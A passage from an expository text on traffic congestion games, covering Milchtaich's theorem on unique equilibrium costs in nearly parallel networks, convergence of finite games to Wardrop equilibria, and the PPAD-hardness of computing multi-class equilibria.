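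If the constant 6/7 is made any larger, only the equilibrium with cost 18/7 remains. If it is made any smaller but stays positive, there is again only one equilibrium, and every driver's cost in it is more than 18/7. A slight improvement to road 2 can therefore make every driver worse off, and the loss does not shrink to zero as the improvement does.

Tolls are also harder to set when there are several equilibria. Griesbach, Harks and colleagues (2025), in *Carbon Pricing in Traffic Networks*, study whether a price on emissions can keep total emissions within a budget. When the emissions of a trip do not depend on traffic, Kakutani's theorem shows that every feasible budget has a price at which some equilibrium stays within it. Other equilibria at the same price may exceed the budget. Suppose one road takes no time but causes one unit of emissions per driver, while another takes time 1 and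 causes none. At a price of 1, time plus the emissions charge is the same on both roads, so every split is an equilibrium and total emissions can be anything from 0 to 1. At any higher price, everyone takes the clean road. Griesbach and colleagues prove that with a single kind of emission there is always a price at which every equilibrium stays within the budget.

### Networks that guarantee unique costs

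Milchtaich determined which networks with one origin and one destination rule out such examples. Call a network *nearly parallel* if it has a single route, or two routes that share no roads, or if we can build it from two such routes by adding one or more parallel paths between the same two points. The theorem is:

*Every driver's cost is the same in all equilibria, for every choice of strictly increasing cost functions, if and only if the network is nearly parallel or consists of nearly parallel networks joined end to end.*

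Braess's network is nearly parallel, since it consists of two separate routes and a link between them. Opening the link can slow everyone down, but it cannot create a second set of equilibrium costs in this model. In the example with equilibria A and B, closing either road 1 or road 3 would leave a nearly parallel network. The full network in that example is one of four minimal networks that fail the condition. The others are its mirror image, with origin and destination exchanged, the network of the second example, and a variant of that second network with an extra road between the two pairs. Every network that fails the condition contains, in a technical sense, one of these four.

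The theorem assumes that roads can be used in both directions and models a one-way road by giving the forbidden direction a very high cost. If the directions are fixed in advance, equilibrium costs are also guaranteed to be unique in some networks outside the family.

Strictly increasing costs are essential for uniqueness. If congestion doesn't affect one class's costs and several routes have equal cost for that class, its drivers can choose among them arbitrarily, and their choice changes everyone else's costs. If the classes' cost functions differ only by constants, such as fixed tolls, no network can have more than one set of equilibrium costs. Multiple equilibrium costs can also arise without constant terms. On the fourth minimal network, Milchtaich finds equilibria with common costs of 0.75 and 0.775 although every road cost is proportional to traffic.

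### Why parallel routes have only one equilibrium flow

Milchtaich had already proved uniqueness for parallel routes in 2000, in the paper that also contains the short existence proof for a population of drivers who differ from one another. Let h and h′ be two equilibrium flows. Let R be the set of routes that carry more traffic under h than under h′, and let J be the set of drivers who are worse off under h than under h′.

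*Under h, only drivers in J use the routes in R.* Under h′, every route in R costs a driver outside J at least as much as the route they use. Under h, every route in R costs more than it did under h′, but the driver's own cost is no higher. Every route in R therefore costs the driver more under h than the route they use, so they use none of the routes in R.

*Under h′, all drivers in J use routes in R.* A route outside R costs no more under h than under h′. A driver who used such a route under h′ could use it under h at no greater cost, and so would not be in J.

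Under h, the traffic on R is therefore at most the size of J, and under h′ it is at least the size of J. But if R contained any route, it would carry more traffic under h than under h′. So R is empty, and since both flows have the same total, they are equal.

The argument works only if the cost of a route depends on the traffic of that route alone. In the first example, route 2–5 carries less traffic in B (4/13) than in A (5/13), but its cost to class II is higher in B (12/13) than in A (10/13) because, in B, class III also uses road 5.

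Unique flows do not determine who takes which route. Suppose the travel time on each of two parallel roads equals x, the amount of traffic on that road, and two classes each contain half the drivers. In equilibrium, half the traffic takes each road, but the classes can mix in any way. Now suppose road 1 takes class 1 an extra 0.1 to travel, and road 2 takes class 2 an extra 0.1. In the only equilibrium, class 1 takes road 2 and class 2 takes road 1. Milchtaich proves that games in which the equilibrium itself is unique are generic, in the topological sense, among all games on parallel routes. The 2005 paper extends this to nearly parallel networks with finitely many classes.

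### From many drivers to a continuum

Real populations are finite, so the continuum model is useful only if its equilibria are close to those of finite games. A game with few drivers can have additional equilibria because a driver who switches roads adds their own weight to the congestion on the new road. Suppose two drivers of weight 1/2 replace the two classes just described, with driver 1 on road 1 and driver 2 on road 2. Each has a cost of 0.6, and both would gain by exchanging roads. But a driver who switches alone would share a road with the other and have a cost of 1, so this assignment is an equilibrium.

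Milchtaich replaces each driver with m smaller copies, keeping the total weight unchanged. In the example, each copy has weight 1/(2m), so a copy that switches alone incurs a cost of 1/2 + 1/(2m). For m ≥ 6, this is less than 0.6, and the bad equilibrium disappears. In general, if the continuum game on parallel routes has a unique equilibrium, the equilibria of the replicas converge to it.

The proof starts with any convergent sequence of equilibria of ever larger replicas. If a positive share of a driver's copies use route r in the limit, some copies also use it in every sufficiently large replica. In those replicas, the cost of r is at most what the cost of any other route s would be with one more copy on it. The weight of that copy tends to zero, so by continuity r costs no more than s in the limit. The limit is therefore an equilibrium of the continuum game. If that game has only one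 equilibrium, every convergent subsequence of a sequence of replica equilibria converges to it, and by compactness so does the whole sequence.

When the equilibrium is not unique, large replicas can stay near different equilibria. Equilibria A and B already exist with 13 drivers of equal weight, four in class I, five in class II and four in class III. A driver who switches adds to the traffic on the new route, which makes switching less attractive than in the continuum. The same is true in every replica, so A and B remain equilibria however many times the population is replicated.

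A finite game may also lack a pure equilibrium even when the corresponding game with a continuum of drivers has one. According to Milchtaich, this can happen with only two drivers if they have different cost functions and travel on Braess's network with an added direct road. A pure equilibrium always exists when drivers of equal weight choose among parallel routes.

### How fast the equilibria converge

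Jacquot and Wan (2018), in *Routing Game on Parallel Networks*, bound the distance for a finite number of players who can each divide their traffic among the routes, like a haulage firm with many lorries. Let X be the total flow on the routes in an equilibrium of the finite game, and X* the flow in the Wardrop equilibrium. If the costs are convex and players care only about congestion, then

|X − X*|² ≤ (2/c₀)(Bδ + C(M + 1)²μ).

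Here μ is the weight of the largest player, and δ measures how much the players' permitted choices differ from those of the drivers they represent. The slopes of the cost functions lie between c₀ and C, B bounds the size of the cost vector, and M bounds the size of an individual choice. If δ is zero, the bound on the distance is proportional to the square root of μ, so halving the bound requires reducing μ to a quarter of its value.

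The bound can be much larger than the actual error. For example, when one unit of traffic chooses between roads with costs x and x + 1/2, 0.75 takes the first road in the Wardrop equilibrium. With n equal players, the inequality gives a distance of at most √(8/n), which falls to 0.1 only at 800 players. Solving for the n-player equilibrium directly gives a flow of 1/2 + n/(4(n + 1)) on the first road, which is already 0.727 with ten players.

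Jacquot and Wan's bound covers a continuum of drivers whose permitted choices differ. They prove a similar bound for individual choices when drivers' preferences over those choices are also sufficiently curved. They suggest using these results to approximate a Wardrop equilibrium by solving a finite game.

The bound on the total flow requires c₀ to be positive. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (2020) considers players who may randomise but cannot split their traffic. Their flows converge in distribution to the Wardrop flows. The paper's estimates of the speed of convergence also require bounds on the slopes, and in one of its examples the gap becomes arbitrarily large as the smallest slope shrinks. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) warns for such reasons that the continuum may be a good substitute only when there are very many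 players.

Total cost can be predictable even when individual flows are not. Wu, Möhring and colleagues (2021), in *A convergence analysis of the price of anarchy in atomic congestion games*, show this for shared cost functions that are polynomials of the same degree. If total demand T grows and the largest player's share of it tends to zero, the relative excess of the worst pure equilibrium's cost, if such an equilibrium exists, over the lowest possible total cost also tends to zero. This excess is at most of the order of 1/T plus the square root of the largest player's share.

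### Finding an equilibrium

When all drivers have the same cost functions, we can compute an equilibrium by minimising the potential used in the existence proof. The potential is convex, so standard methods do this in polynomial time. If a game has a convex potential, its equilibria form a convex set, so a game with three isolated equilibria, like the first example, cannot have a convex potential. For games like this, existence follows from Kakutani's theorem, which gives no procedure for finding the fixed point.

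Computer scientists describe the difficulty of such problems with the class PPAD, short for "polynomial parity argument on directed graphs". In *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, Klimm and Warode (2018) describe a PPAD problem as having a finite but possibly exponential number of states. Each state has at most one predecessor and at most one successor, both quick to compute. One known state has a successor but no predecessor. The path that starts there must end, and the task is to find its end or the end of some other path. Following the path may take exponentially many steps.

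A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with finitely many strategies is PPAD-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

Meunier and Pradeau showed that finding an equilibrium with several classes is in PPAD if costs are affine and strictly increasing, but left open whether the problem is PPAD-complete. Klimm and Warode proved that it is PPAD-hard even with two classes. *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* then extended membership to piecewise-linear costs, using a method that turns a fixed-point proof into a proof of membership. Games with these costs always have a rational equilibrium, but games with other costs may not. For example, if one road has cost x² and the other has cost 1/2, the equilibrium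 flow on the first road is x = 1/√2, which an algorithm that outputs rational numbers can only approximate.

### Why two classes are enough for hardness

The simplest hardness proof is due to Griesbach and colleagues, and also concerns nonatomic games. Take any game between two players with n strategies each, in which the first player pays Aₖₗ and the second Bₖₗ if they choose strategies k and l. Build n parallel roads and two classes of mass 1. If xₖ and yₗ are the shares of the classes on roads k and l, let the costs be

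Σ Aₖₗyₗ for class 1 on road k, summing over l, and Σ Bₖₗxₖ for class 2 on road l, summing over k.

These are the players' expected costs when they randomise with probabilities x and y. Therefore, the Wardrop equilibria of the traffic game are the Nash equilibria of the original game, and finding one in the traffic game is as hard as finding one in the original. The game of patrols and vans has this form with n = 2.

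In this construction, a class's cost on one road depends on traffic elsewhere. Klimm and Warode achieve nearly the same effect when each road's cost depends only on its own total traffic. They arrange n² blocks of roads in a square. Class 1 crosses one row of blocks and class 2 one column. In each block, each driver of class 1 chooses one of T alternative roads, which have a cost only for class 1, while every driver of class 2 who crosses the block uses all T. If class 1 sends x through the row and class 2 sends y down the column, each of the T roads in the block where they meet carries x/T + y. For large T, class 1's cost therefore depends almost entirely on class 2's choice of column. The construction treats class 2 in the same way. A Wardrop equilibrium then gives an approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, which is already PPAD-hard to find.

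The overlap of routes is essential to this construction. On parallel roads with affine costs that depend only on each road's total traffic, Meunier and Pradeau's polynomial algorithm works for any fixed number of classes. If we knew which roads each class uses, the equilibrium conditions would be linear equations and inequalities, which are easy to solve. The algorithm lists possible combinations of roads and tests them one by one, and since an equilibrium exists, one of them must succeed. With K classes, E roads and V junctions, counting the origin and destination, the length of the list is of the order of

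(K²E)^(K(V − 1)).

For two classes on parallel roads, this grows as the square of the number of roads. With ten junctions, it grows as the eighteenth power.

### Finitely many players and practical methods

Klimm and Warode's main theorem concerns finitely many players with divisible flow, not a continuum. Finding an equilibrium in this setting is also PPAD-complete when players have their own affine costs, even with two players. To prove membership in PPAD, they start at zero demand and follow an equilibrium as all demands change in proportion, sometimes lowering the demands before raising them further. They also show that the number of equilibria is odd, apart from exceptional values of the constants and demands. Milchtaich's nonatomic example also has an odd number of equilibria, namely three.

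If finitely many players of equal weight share cost functions but must each send all their traffic along one route, the game has a potential, but it is no longer a convex function on a convex set. Klimm and Warode cite proofs that finding a pure equilibrium of such a game is, in general, as hard as any local search problem. Finding a mixed equilibrium is a different problem, which *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* (2020) proves equivalent to finding a fixed point of gradient descent on a smooth function.

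Hardness results concern the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier to solve. Meunier and Pradeau also developed a pivoting algorithm, which moves from one candidate set of roads to the next, much as the simplex method does in linear programming, and found it efficient in their experiments. The more common practical method fixes the flows of all classes but one, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats this for each class in turn. The known convergence guarantees require the classes to affect one another only weakly. In the game of patrols and vans, this method can repeat the cycle of four moves forever.
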